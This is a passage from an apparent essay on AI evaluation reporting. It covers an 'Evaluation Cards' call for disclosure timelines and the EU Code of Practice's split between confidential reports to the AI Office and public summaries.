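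*Evaluation Cards* asks for a timeline that shows when each audience received the results. If outside reviewers first saw them a month after release, their review can't have influenced the decision to release the model.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also separates confidential from public reporting. Companies that choose to sign it must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that may pose systemic risks, covering how they assessed those risks and what safeguards they use. They have to publish only a summary of the report, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks. The public may therefore see just one sentence saying that no failure was found, even when the regulator has the evidence behind it.
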